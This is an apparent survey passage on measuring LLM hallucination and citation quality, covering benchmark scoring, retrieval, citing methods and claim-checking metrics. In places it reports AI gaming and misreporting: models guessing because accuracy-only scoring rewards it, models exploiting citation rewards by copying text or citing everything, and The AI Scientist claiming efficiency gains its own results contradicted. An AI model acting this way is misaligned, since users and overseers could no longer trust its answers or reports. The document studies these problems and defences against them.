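Publishers also use the same label for different quantities. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) defines "hallucination rate" as the share of all questions answered wrongly. Fable 5.1's rate would be 22% by that definition.

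Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance. Readers can't compare either version with Carbon's 11% unless they know the formula and the questions behind the figures.

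### What the net score still leaves out

The net score is better evidence of reliability than accuracy is, because it counts wrong answers against the model. But like accuracy, it doesn't show whether the model had grounds for its answers. Under the test's instructions, the model must give "JUST the answer (no explanation)", so even for the invented model's 50 right answers, neither the grader nor a reader would have a reason or source to check.

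Hedged answers also get no credit. In one grading example, a model is asked who first proposed the fake-barn thought experiment in epistemology. It replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, but the grader counts the reply as an abstention. The rule is defensible for a test of definite answers, though the reply would be useful to a reader who could look up both names.

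Fable 5.1 may not have produced all the answers, so the score belongs to the product as a whole. The board lists the model with a "fallback". When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5, it explained that this means the product can pass messages flagged for safety to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across the company's main set of tests, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience.

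A single benchmark score raises the generality problem from the previous section, because it averages over 42 topics and models perform differently across them. In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, while Grok 4 led in health. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital would learn more from a model's score on the health questions than from its overall rank.

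The questions are also hard by design, so the error rate of one in four does not apply to easier questions, such as the year a famous bridge opened. Accuracy depends heavily on how often a fact appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for an idealised case in which facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound does not imply a similar minimum error rate for capital cities, which appear many times.

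### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." Researchers at OpenAI compared this in 2025 to an exam without negative marking, where a student may as well guess because a blank is certain to score nothing. They proved that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, because whatever the model believes, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right and so has an expected score above zero.

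The same holds for a system with a search tool, because searches sometimes fail, and a guess then still scores higher than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The accuracy score is higher for o4-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

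They then told both models to make their best guess whenever they were unsure. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini's stayed about the same at 20.2%. So GPT-5-mini had at least as much in memory as o4-mini, and o4-mini's lead in the first test came from guessing more often.

The remedy is an old one from human exams: subtract points for wrong answers. Let q be the model's probability of being right, which researchers have to elicit or estimate. Let L be the penalty for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. The expected score for answering is

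q × 1 − (1 − q) × L

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. To make the model answer only when q is above some threshold t, set the expected score to zero at q = t:

t − (1 − t) × L = 0, so L = t / (1 − t)

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2, which the 2026 paper corrects.) If a model is 60% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading, its expected score is +0.6, so it should answer.

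AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of L = 1, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0.5, so a model that maximises the score should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues object that this threshold does not suit every use, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for a lift. A penalty of 3 would change the ranking. Fable 5.1's 68 right and 22 wrong answers would earn about 2 points, while Carbon would get about 45 and the invented model 44. These scores are recalculated from existing results, and the models might have declined more often if they had been told about the higher penalty.

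That possibility is the reason for what Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, a question that includes the rule for scoring its answer. AA-Omniscience gives only part of the rule. Its instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but they don't give the penalty for a wrong answer, so they leave unspecified how confident the model should be before it answers.

Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a simple check against hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading the check lowered every model's accuracy. GPT-5 fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would have dropped it. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the questions stated the scoring, the check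 helped all four models at every penalty. (At a penalty of zero it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

This is good evidence that accuracy scoring penalises a useful safeguard, but weaker evidence that changing the scoring would make models more honest about what they don't know. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. They were told the penalty for an error and still answered too often. Perhaps their training had rewarded guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue, or they could not judge their own chances well enough. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and it can't show whether developers would train models differently if leaderboards changed.

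Kalai and colleagues also concede that ordinary questions are closer to real use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be. A full evaluation would probably need both ordinary questions and questions that state how confident the chatbot should be.

### Memory and fidelity to a document

The tests discussed so far gave the models no documents to read. A model can recall facts well and still be poor at sticking to a document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of four tests from Google and reports their average as one overall score.

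FACTS Parametric is a closed-book test of 2,104 questions, such as what the boiling point of triphosgene is. Wikipedia contains every answer, and five openly available models failed every question in a first round of filtering. FACTS Grounding gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request, such as a summary, and tells it to use only the document. Two judge models then read the response. The response counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support and the response properly addresses the request. The second condition stops a model from scoring well with vague remarks that are hard to get wrong.

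The results below date from December 2025, so they are history as a ranking of models.

| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search | Overall, including a test on images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 50.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 52.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9 on Grounding, which tests answers based on a supplied document, and 30.7 on Parametric, which tests answers from memory. o3 did far better than Flash on Parametric and far worse on Grounding, yet their overall averages are less than two points apart. A difference in difficulty between the tests could explain the gap in Flash's scores, but not why the two models rank in opposite orders. The average would not help someone choose between them for summarising contracts.

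Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the two judges for Grounding, and models tend to rate their own output too highly. The suite uses two judges to reduce this bias. The bias may have raised Flash's score somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain Flash's lead of more than 30 points over o3, especially as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 scored about the same as Flash.

More recent scores are higher. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported in March that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the top scores on both Parametric (78.93%) and Search (85.56%).

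The Search test lets a model consult the web before it answers, but it doesn't measure grounding, because its grader compares only the final answer with a reference answer. Cheng and colleagues removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, but they acknowledge that they can't guarantee that other models, whose training data differ, would need to search for the rest. A model could therefore search several times, ignore the results, answer from memory and get full marks.

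### A faithful answer from a false document

FACTS Grounding comes closest to testing support, but its judges compare the response with the supplied document without checking whether the document is true. Suppose the document is the travel page with the wrong opening date for the bridge. A model that follows its instructions and answers "1934" passes, while one that correctly answers "1932" from memory fails because the document doesn't support that year. A closed-book test would fail the first answer and pass the second, because it checks whether an answer is correct and not whether the model had support for it.

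Both graders are right. A lawyer who asks what a contract says wants its actual terms, including any errors. A visitor who asks when the bridge opened wants the correct year, so a perfect Grounding score helps the visitor only if the pages the system reads are accurate.

The judges' scores also don't show whether the model took a claim from the document or from memory. Grounding in FACTS therefore means only that the supplied text supports the claim, which is enough for citation correctness but not for citation faithfulness.

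## Finding sources and attaching them to claims

Suppose a user asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and how long it took to build. A good answer makes two claims: the bridge opened on 19 March 1932, and construction took almost a decade. Each claim needs a source, and the system can go wrong at several points before it attaches one.

### From the question to a cited answer

The developer first chooses which documents the system may search, such as the open web, a list of trusted sites or a company's own files. No later step can make up for a missing document, and some documents lose part of their content during preparation. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions from the ACL Anthology, a library of about 120,000 research papers on language technology. The researchers left out more than 5,000 papers that other publishers host. Their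 conversion software replaced figures and some formulas with placeholders, so the system cannot find a result that appears only in a figure.

Software then cuts each document into passages, and a bad cut can separate a date from its event. If one passage ends with the year 1932 and the next begins "It opened in March", a search may return the second without the first. Recski and colleagues reduced this risk by cutting at section boundaries, keeping tables whole and putting section titles at the top of each passage.

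The search can miss the right document even when the collection contains it. One test query came from a 1991 paper on parsing, the analysis of sentence structure. The top five passages came from four other papers, all with the right vocabulary, but annotators judged only two passages relevant.

A search usually finds more passages than the model can use, so a ranking program puts the most promising first. It may count shared words or use a small model to compare meanings. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested both methods by mixing the passages that belonged to an answer with five misleading ones. A misleading passage came first in 22.5% of cases when they ranked by shared words and in 6.6% when they ranked by meaning. They had picked the misleading passages for their shared words, which put ranking by shared words at a disadvantage.

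A passage can still be similar in meaning to a claim without supporting it. For example, a passage that gives 1932 as the opening year and one that denies it both rank high, because they are about the same thing. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that larger models cannot fix this mismatch between similarity and support. That is right about similarity scores but too strong for whole systems, because the model that writes the answer can read both passages and detect that they disagree.

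The system puts the best passages into the model's context. If it includes too few, the construction dates may be missing, and if it includes too many, the model may overlook them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations. The researchers varied how many tool calls, such as searches, an agent could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed a factual check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, but their scoring may explain part of the fall, since it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Newer models may cope better.

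When the model writes the answer, it may fill a gap from memory, such as how long construction took. It can also attach a citation to the wrong claim. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The response cites three documents for the book's title and two for the statement that it is a novel, but none for "three months", the answer to the user's question.

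### Citing while writing or afterwards

Current methods of attaching sources build on three earlier systems. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) collected quotations while browsing and cited them in its answers. DeepMind trained GopherCite (2022) using human ratings to support its answers with exact quotations. RARR (2022) searched for evidence on the claims in a finished text and revised the text where the evidence contradicted it.

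A model that cites while writing receives numbered passages and writes a passage's number after a claim. This method needs no second search, and the model can fit its wording to what the passage supports. But the model predicts the number like any other token, so it isn't guaranteed to cite the right passage.

The alternative is to write a draft first, then search for support for each claim and cite what the search finds. This works on any text, including text from a model that had no search tool. It requires an extra round of searching, and a search for support tends to find pages that agree with the draft. If the draft came from memory, the citations are post-rationalised, because the claims didn't come from the cited pages.

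Citing sources for more claims can also produce more wrong citations. Suppose an answer makes ten claims. A cautious system cites sources for four of them, all correctly. A thorough system cites sources for all ten, and seven of the citations are right. The thorough system gives the reader three more supported claims, but also three misleading citations.

In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on four sets of questions and claims. Their "coverage" is the share of expected citations that appear in the answer. Their "correctness" combines precision, the share of the system's citations that are right, with recall, the share of expected citations that the system found.

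| Test set | Citing while writing: coverage | Citing while writing: correctness | Citing afterwards: coverage | Citing afterwards: correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALCE (open questions) | 37% | 21% | 75% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 12% | 78% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 27% | 99% | 26% |
| FEVER (short factual claims) | 27% | 94% | 74% | 75% |

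Saxena and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness, but in these figures it is clear only on FEVER. On ALCE, citing afterwards did better on both measures. The FEVER row is also puzzling because the paper defines coverage and recall in nearly the same words, yet coverage was 27%, while a correctness of 94% requires a recall of at least 89%. Coverage and recall must differ in a way the definitions leave out.

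Search made a bigger difference than whether the model added citations while writing or afterwards. On FEVER, when the model cited while writing, giving it retrieved passages raised correctness from 27% to 77%. Nearly all the tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so they are weak evidence about which approach suits current models. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for high-stakes work. That seems reasonable if a person will open every source, but less so if readers will assume the model relied on the sources it cites.

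### Selecting passages and copying quotations

A system can also choose its evidence before it writes anything. In ACL-Verbatim, an extraction program marks words in the retrieved passages as relevant, and the answer consists only of those words. The term "hallucination-free" in the paper's subtitle is accurate in the sense that every sentence comes from a real paper, but a sentence may still be wrong, irrelevant, or misleading without its context.

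Picking the relevant words from a passage turned out to be hard. Recski and colleagues compared programs with human annotators on 100 pairs of queries and passages. The best program, a small model with 150 million weights, scored 53.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall over words. The best large language model scored 48.7. Part of the difficulty is that relevance is a matter of judgement. The annotators kept 92 of about 4,700 characters in one passage and 1,447 of 1,902 in another. The test used only 20 queries, so the small model's lead may not hold up, but the result does suggest that extraction can take little compute.

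The larger drawback is that such a system is limited in what it can express. If the museum's page gives only the start and end dates of construction, the system can print both dates but can't work out that the bridge took almost a decade to build. A looser version lets a model write its own sentences from the selected passages. This makes the answer easier to read, but the model can again add or distort something.

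Another compromise is to let the model make claims in its own words but require an exact quotation for each, which ordinary software then looks for in the source. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) applied this to 224 facts from satellite test records. A program blanked any extracted value if its quotation wasn't in the records, if the quotation's numbers and units didn't match the value, or if the value failed further rules for particular fields. Every remaining value from the model Qwen-plus was correct, but the checks had also removed some correct values. The researchers settled the rules for particular fields after seeing the model's errors, so the method would probably do worse on new records.

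Checking quotations takes almost no computation, but requiring an exact match rejects many real ones. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) tested 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals and found exact matches for 90.12%. Some of the rest were real quotations that failed because they came from a part of the database that the check didn't search, or because the database stored quotation marks with an extra character.

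*GRACE* (2026), a project on Canadian law, used graded matching instead. The check accepted only exact matches, matches that differed only in formatting, and quotations whose fragments all appeared in the act. It allowed fragments because the model, like lawyers, often joined the opening of a legal provision to a later subparagraph and skipped the text between them. Accepting fragments can let a false quotation through. A model could shorten "The bridge opened in 1932 and the café in 1934" to "The bridge opened … in 1934", and the check would accept it because both fragments are in the source.

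Even an unbroken quotation may not support the claim. *TASCopilot* (2026), which describes an assistant for physics experiments, correctly notes that locating a quotation shows only that the text is there. For legal citations, *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tells a judge model to check that the quoted words appear on the cited page and that the page supports the specific claim, not just discusses the same topic.

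### Interfaces that return the cited passage

Developers used to build quotation checks themselves. Simon Willison, a software developer, credits Matt Yeung with describing "Deterministic Quoting" in April 2024, a method in which software copies the quoted text so that the model can't alter it. Willison noted in January 2025 that this took complicated code, and that a new feature of Anthropic's programming interface now handled the difficult part. Developers who use the feature still have to find the documents themselves.

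Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature in which software splits each document into sentences and the model marks which ones support each part of its answer. The software then turns these marks into quoted text with a location. For a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", the answer "green" comes with the first sentence and the character positions 0 to 20. For PDFs, the location is a page number.

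Anthropic guarantees that the pointers are valid, so a quotation cannot be invented. But the model chooses which sentence to cite, and that sentence may not support the claim. Some claims may get no citation, and a request for only structured data may return few or none. The feature can't cite images or scanned pages without readable text. It slightly increases the amount of text the model has to read, but customers don't pay for the quoted text as output.

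Web search tools usually cite sources less precisely. OpenAI's tool returns the address and title of each cited page and marks the part of the *answer* that the citation covers. A reader who wants to check the bridge's opening date has to find it on the museum's page. Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata* describes a similar arrangement, which links each segment of an answer to web pages. Google's older models also returned a confidence score for how well each page supported its segment, but that field has been empty since Gemini 2.5.

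The extra precision saves an auditor time, because checking one sentence takes seconds, while searching a long report for a single figure may take minutes. But a reader who sees only the cited sentence may miss a correction in the next paragraph.

### Training models to cite

All these methods can work without further training of the model. A developer can also train the model to cite better by rewarding it for supported claims.

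Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, did this for agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. Rewarding only right final answers also rewards lucky ones. Suppose the question is when the premier who opened the Sydney Harbour Bridge was born. An agent could guess the year without finding out who the premier was. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a model split each training question into small statements, such as "this person opened the bridge" and "this person was born in that year". An agent gets credit for a statement only if its answer names the person, the cited pages support the statement, and a chain of supported statements connects it to the final answer. The full reward is

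R = (1 − α) × O + α × O × S

where O is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, S is the agent's share of credited statements divided by the best share among its attempts at that question, and α is 0.3. A right answer without any support earns 0.7, one with the best support earns 1, and a wrong answer earns 0 whatever it cites. A lucky guess still earns most of the reward, but training compares attempts at the same question, so the difference pushes the model towards supported answers.

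On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the larger of their two models answered 24.8% of the questions correctly after this training and 18.9% after training on right answers alone. Rewarding support therefore need not reduce accuracy, though these figures don't measure how many citations were right.

Models also learn to exploit such rewards. Zhang and colleagues counted at most 20 cited pages per answer, because an agent could otherwise cite everything it had opened. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) describe models copying retrieved text word for word, which makes their citations look precise. They had a second model look for such habits during training and write new grading rules against them. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives 40% of its citation reward for citation structure, which a model might earn with sources that support none of its claims. Its judge may also call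 a statement "fully supported" when the source supports only "most information" in it.

Training takes a lot of computation, but it is done once rather than for every answer. Shao and colleagues spent 27,000 hours of processor time on the final training run for DR Tulu, a research agent with 8 billion weights. Its score on a test of scientific reports that includes citation quality rose from 72.3 to 88.3 over this stage. This improvement is poor evidence for citation rewards, however, because the results were similar when they split one run in two and switched off the separate citation reward in one branch.

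*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the paper that a scientific author cited in a given passage. The model can choose only from papers it has retrieved from an index, so it can't invent a reference. Training rewards the model for matching the author's choice, although authors sometimes cite badly and another paper may support the claim just as well.

### Choosing sources worth relying on

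Even a perfect citation method would cite the travel page for 1934 if the search returned nothing better. Developers can limit this risk by filtering sites. OpenAI's search tool accepts a list of up to 100 sites to allow or 100 to block, and its example on a diabetes drug allows PubMed and the World Health Organization and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Allowing only listed sites excludes good pages elsewhere, and blocking works only for bad sites that someone has already noticed.

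Where possible, a claim should rest on a primary source, one with direct access to the fact. The bridge operator's page is a primary source for the current toll, and a judgment is a primary source for what a court decided. A derivative source repeats or interprets what others recorded. The museum's page is derivative on the events of 1932, but it is still a good source because the museum can consult records and correct mistakes. Primary sources can be biased. A company is the primary source for its product's test results, but it benefits when they look good, so a reader should want someone else's results as well.

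Agreement between pages counts for much less if one copied the other. If two independent pages each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%, but if the second copied the first, it is still 10%. So when a system finds the year 1934 on five travel sites, all five may be repeating the same mistake. Identical wording, a shared odd error or links to the same page are signs of copying. An auditor should trace each page back as far as possible and count the original sources.

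AI-written pages make this harder because a model can reword a claim every time it repeats it. For example, one system could write a travel page with the wrong date, a search engine could index it, and another system could cite it as outside evidence. Rasheed and colleagues report that AI-fabricated papers have appeared in Google Scholar, where research agents can find and summarise them, and that papers at leading venues have included invented references. These cases show that false material reaches the places where systems search, but not how often systems then cite it.

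Someone can also plant a page for AI systems to find by guessing what users will ask and filling the page with the words of the question and the preferred answer. In the test by Ding and colleagues, passages that merely shared many words with an answer often beat the right ones when the ranking counted words, which suggests why this could work. Ranking by meaning is a weaker defence here than it was in that test, because a planted page really is about the question. A better defence is to require a second source with a different origin for any claim that matters, and to be suspicious of a claim that appears only on new or unknown sites.

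### Records that link each claim to its evidence

Neither a list of references at the end of a report nor a log of the system's actions shows which source supports which claim, or which sources disagreed. Rasheed and colleagues discuss The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. One of its papers reported making neural network training more efficient, although its own results showed 23% more computation and 18% more time. The logs recorded which code had run, but evaluators still spent hours working out how the system had reached its conclusion.

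Rasheed and colleagues propose a record in the form of a graph. It has an entry for every source, with an excerpt and the time of access, an entry for every reasoning step, and an entry for every claim in the answer. Labelled links show whether one entry supports, contradicts or refines another, or is a prerequisite for it. They define four measures on this record:

- provenance coverage = claims with a complete path back to a source / all claims
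- provenance soundness = citations whose source supports the claim / all citations
- contradiction transparency = contradictions reported / contradictions among the sources
- audit effort = the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim

Suppose an answer about the bridge makes three claims. It cites the museum for the opening date and the page of dimensions for the length of construction, but cites nothing for the claim that Jack Lang opened the bridge. The system also read the travel page, which gives 1934 as the opening year, but the answer doesn't mention this. Two of the three claims have a citation, so coverage is 67%. One of the two citations supports its claim, so soundness is 50%. The answer leaves out the only contradiction the system found, so contradiction transparency is 0%.

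The measures are easier to define than to calculate. Measuring contradiction transparency requires someone to find every contradiction, including those the system missed. Measuring soundness requires a reliable way to judge support. If the model writes the reasoning steps, they may also differ from how it produced the claim.

Two sources can also seem to disagree when they don't. One page may date the bridge to January 1932, when construction ended, and another to March 1932, when it opened. *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (Zappa, 2026) proposes storing every claim with the conditions under which it holds. In its example, two biology databases list different sugar molecules at the same position on a protein. The entries contradict each other if both observations come from the same organism and tissue, but not if the conditions differ. The record would also include where the claim came from,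 whether a person, a calculation or a model produced it, and whether anyone has since disputed or retracted it.

Earlier formats such as nanopublications, which store a scientific claim with its origin and author, do part of this. Writing such records by hand took too much work for most fields, and Zappa argues that AI extraction has reduced that work. His proposal is still a research plan. Each field would have to decide which conditions to record, and if a field left out one that mattered, the software could not distinguish a real contradiction from two compatible observations.

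## Checking whether a source supports a claim

To judge whether sources support an answer, a checker has to split the answer into claims, reword each claim so it makes sense on its own, decide which claims need a source, find the relevant passage, and judge how much of the claim it supports. A mistake by the checker at any step can look like a mistake in the answer. Because the check only compares the text of the claim with the text of the source, it can't show whether the model took the claim from that source.

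### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, gave a formal definition of support, which they call being "attributable to identified sources". Let s be a claim, t the time at which someone makes it, and P the passages that the system supplies as its source. The claim is attributable to P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence

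"According to P, s"

where s is read as of time t. The time matters for claims such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which is true now but was false in 2010.

The test needs a standalone claim, which a reader can interpret knowing only when it was made. Suppose a user asks how old Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "He was 25 years old". Nobody can test this reply by itself, because "he" could be anyone. "George Harrison was 25 years old" is still incomplete, because it doesn't specify when. The full claim is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A paragraph that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports this claim, even though it doesn't state his age.

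Rashkin and colleagues had people apply the test in two stages. Annotators first read the answer without the source and decided whether they understood it. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported the answer. Hiding the source at first proved crucial because annotators who can see it tend to fill gaps in the answer themselves. An answer counted as unsupported if it was misleadingly worded, lacked important context or changed even a slight detail.

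On the four sets of texts in the study, pairs of annotators gave the same support verdict 88% to 92% of the time. They agreed less often with two of the researchers, who judged a small sample more carefully, matching them 86% of the time on news summaries and 78% on answers to questions. The annotators were usually more lenient. For example, they accepted a document about "mayer" as support for a claim about John Mayer, but the researchers did not. Only 54% of the understandable human-written reference summaries of news articles were judged to be supported, so a system's score means little without a score for human-written text on the same task.

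### Splitting an answer into claims

Rashkin and colleagues judged whole answers, so one unsupported detail was enough to fail a long summary. Splitting the answer into separate claims and checking each one shows which detail is unsupported.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a method in which a language model processes each sentence in three steps. It removes unverifiable content, resolves ambiguity, and splits what remains into claims. In "They will update the policy next year", the model has to infer from the surrounding text who "they" are, which policy is meant, and which year. If readers would probably disagree about the meaning, Claimify leaves the sentence out. Otherwise, it puts any added context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a checker can see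 which words the model inferred.

A checker can reach the wrong verdict when a claim is missing context. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a sentence reporting that John Smith supported government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find him opposing regulation of AI, and the checker will wrongly mark the claim false. But adding too much context gives the source more to support. If a program expands "Lang opened the bridge" to "Jack Lang, born in 1876, opened the bridge", the source must also support his year of birth. The paper therefore recommends claims that stand alone with as little added information as possible.

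There is no natural smallest claim. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits into one claim about each state, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that the splitting could continue down to "California exists". How finely an answer is split affects the percentage of its claims that count as supported. Suppose an answer contains one wrong date and one accurate description. If the description counts as one claim, 50% of the claims are supported, but if it is split into nine, 90% are. When Metropolitansky and Larson ran four methods for extracting claims on answers from Microsoft's Copilot, the number of claims ranged from about 7,400 to 27,700.

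The methods also made different kinds of errors. Of the claims that a method called DnD extracted, 11% did not follow from the answer, so a checker would have judged the system on claims it never made. For Claimify and another method, VeriScore, the figure was about 1%. But VeriScore captured only 56% of the verifiable details, compared with 88% for Claimify. Omissions are especially easy to miss because the later steps check only the claims that were extracted. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a checker for legal answers, acknowledges that its human annotators labelled only the claims the tool had extracted, so they could not notice any it had dropped.

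Splitting can be reliable enough for some purposes. *VetScore* (2026) checked by hand how 120 passages from veterinary answers had been split and found problems in 11. Most were minor, and correcting the faulty splits barely changed the average score.

A model that splits an answer into claims may accidentally correct errors in the answer. If the answer says a bridge opened in 1934 when it actually opened in 1932, the model might write 1932 in the extracted claim, and the check would miss the error. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) instructs the model to copy each claim exactly as written, even if it seems wrong.

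Not every sentence needs a source. Annotators judged that 63% of the sentences in the Copilot answers contained a factual claim. For long research reports, *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks only claims that could affect the overall judgement of the report. It looks at the cited page first and then does a limited search for other evidence. This saves work, but evidence found elsewhere supports only the claim itself, and the citation may still be wrong.

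### Finding the passage and giving a verdict

When a citation points to a whole paper, the checker has to find the right passage. *Peerify* (2026) includes a test built from claims taken directly from research manuscripts, so every claim has support somewhere in its manuscript. Every search method in the test retrieved less than 55% of the supporting passages in its first ten results. If the search misses the passage, the judge correctly reports that the text it was given doesn't support the claim, which looks like a mistake in judgement. In other cases the judge had the right passage but called the support partial because the passage didn't repeat one detail, such as an exact count, word for word.

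Many studies use four verdicts. A passage fully supports a claim if it supports every point, and partially supports it if it supports only some. It gives no support if it supports none, and it contradicts the claim if the two conflict. For example, if the claim is that a bridge opened in 1934, a page that gives 1932 as the opening year contradicts it, and a page that lists only the bridge's dimensions gives no support. *LLMpedia* (2026) reports that people and a judge model agreed least on contradiction, because they often differed over whether the evidence conflicted with a claim or just didn't mention it.

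Counting partial support can greatly change a model's score and how it compares with other models. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 222 invented clinical questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with sections of medical guidelines. The models had to back every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 did this for 98.0% of its claims. A judge model that saw only the question, the claim and its quotations rated 97.7% of the claims as at least partly supported, but only 37.1% as fully supported. For GPT-5.4, the judge's figures were 98.3% and 75.6%.

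Zhang and colleagues then searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, which raised the share of Opus 5's claims that were fully supported to 85.1%. Most of its claims therefore had full support in the guidelines, but the model had quoted too little for a clinician to verify them from the quotations alone.

### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced two widely used measures with a benchmark called ALCE. Citation recall is the share of sentences fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentence. Both depend on a function φ(text, s), which is 1 if the text supports the sentence s and 0 if it doesn't. Let C be the set of passages cited for s.

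- The sentence has a recall of 1 if C contains at least one passage and φ(all of C together, s) = 1. Otherwise its recall is 0.
- A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. In other words, the passage can't support the sentence alone, and the other passages support it without any help.
- A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise its precision is 0.

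The table applies these rules to an invented answer. Assume that the museum's page supports each of the first three sentences.

| Sentence | Cited pages | Recall | Citations that count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened on 19 March 1932. | Museum's page, and a history page with the same date | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Jack Lang opened the bridge. | Museum's page, and the page of dimensions | 1 | 1 of 2 |
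| Construction of the bridge had ended that January. | Museum's page | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| The bridge carries trains as well as cars. | Page of dimensions | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| The bridge has fireworks on New Year's Eve. | None | 0 | None |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67%. The last two sentences are true, but they lower recall because no cited source supports them.

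The history page is redundant, but it counts because it supports the date by itself. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because writers often cite several sources for an important claim, and readers may find that useful. Two pages that each support half of a sentence also count, because removing either would leave the sentence without full support.

However, the rule can go wrong when a page supports only part of a sentence. Suppose a sentence gives both the opening date and the length of construction. Two of its cited pages give only the date, and a third gives only the length. Neither date page supports the whole sentence, and removing either one leaves enough support, so ALCE counts both as irrelevant, even though removing both would leave the date unsupported. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method penalises some partial support unfairly, because the model they used for φ could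 only output yes or no.

A system can also get high citation scores without giving useful answers. When Gao and colleagues used the top search result as the whole answer and cited it, citation recall and precision were both 99.4%. Using only the first two sentences of that result gave 98.7% on both, but these answers contained 19% of the expected facts, compared with 40% for ChatGPT's answers. Evaluations should therefore separately measure whether the answer addresses the question.

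### How automatic judges work

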